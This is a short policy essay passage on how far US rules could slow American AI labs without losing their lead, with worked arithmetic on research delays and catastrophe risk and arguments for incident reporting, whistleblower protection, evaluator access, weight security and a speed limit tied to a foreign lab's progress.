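How long a country could slow its own labs without losing its lead depends on the size of that lead. Suppose American labs are six months ahead and must wait 90 days before using each new model for research. If each model makes research 1.5 times as fast, each wait sets them back 30 days. With three new models a year, they would lose three months of their lead annually, and a foreign lab that kept its own pace would catch up after two years. Catching up might take longer in practice, because followers learn from the leaders' products and publications and would have less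 to copy.

The law also has to reduce the total danger, not just move it abroad. Suppose American labs have an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period and foreign labs have a 4% chance. If the risks are independent, the overall chance is about 12%. A law that halved the American risk would lower the overall chance to about 8%. But if foreign labs sped up in response and doubled their risk, the overall chance would return to about 12%.

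Rules that require incident reports, protect whistleblowers and give evaluators regular access avoid this problem because they would barely slow the labs, leaving their lead almost intact. Requiring labs to protect model weights could even extend that lead by making theft harder. The case for these rules barely depends on what China does, but a long delay or a halt to training would need either a comfortable lead or an agreement that both countries can verify.

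Congress could also make a speed limit depend on the foreign threat, for example by relaxing it if a foreign lab came within three months of the frontier. Someone other than the American labs would have to measure the gap, since each of them would gain by understating it.
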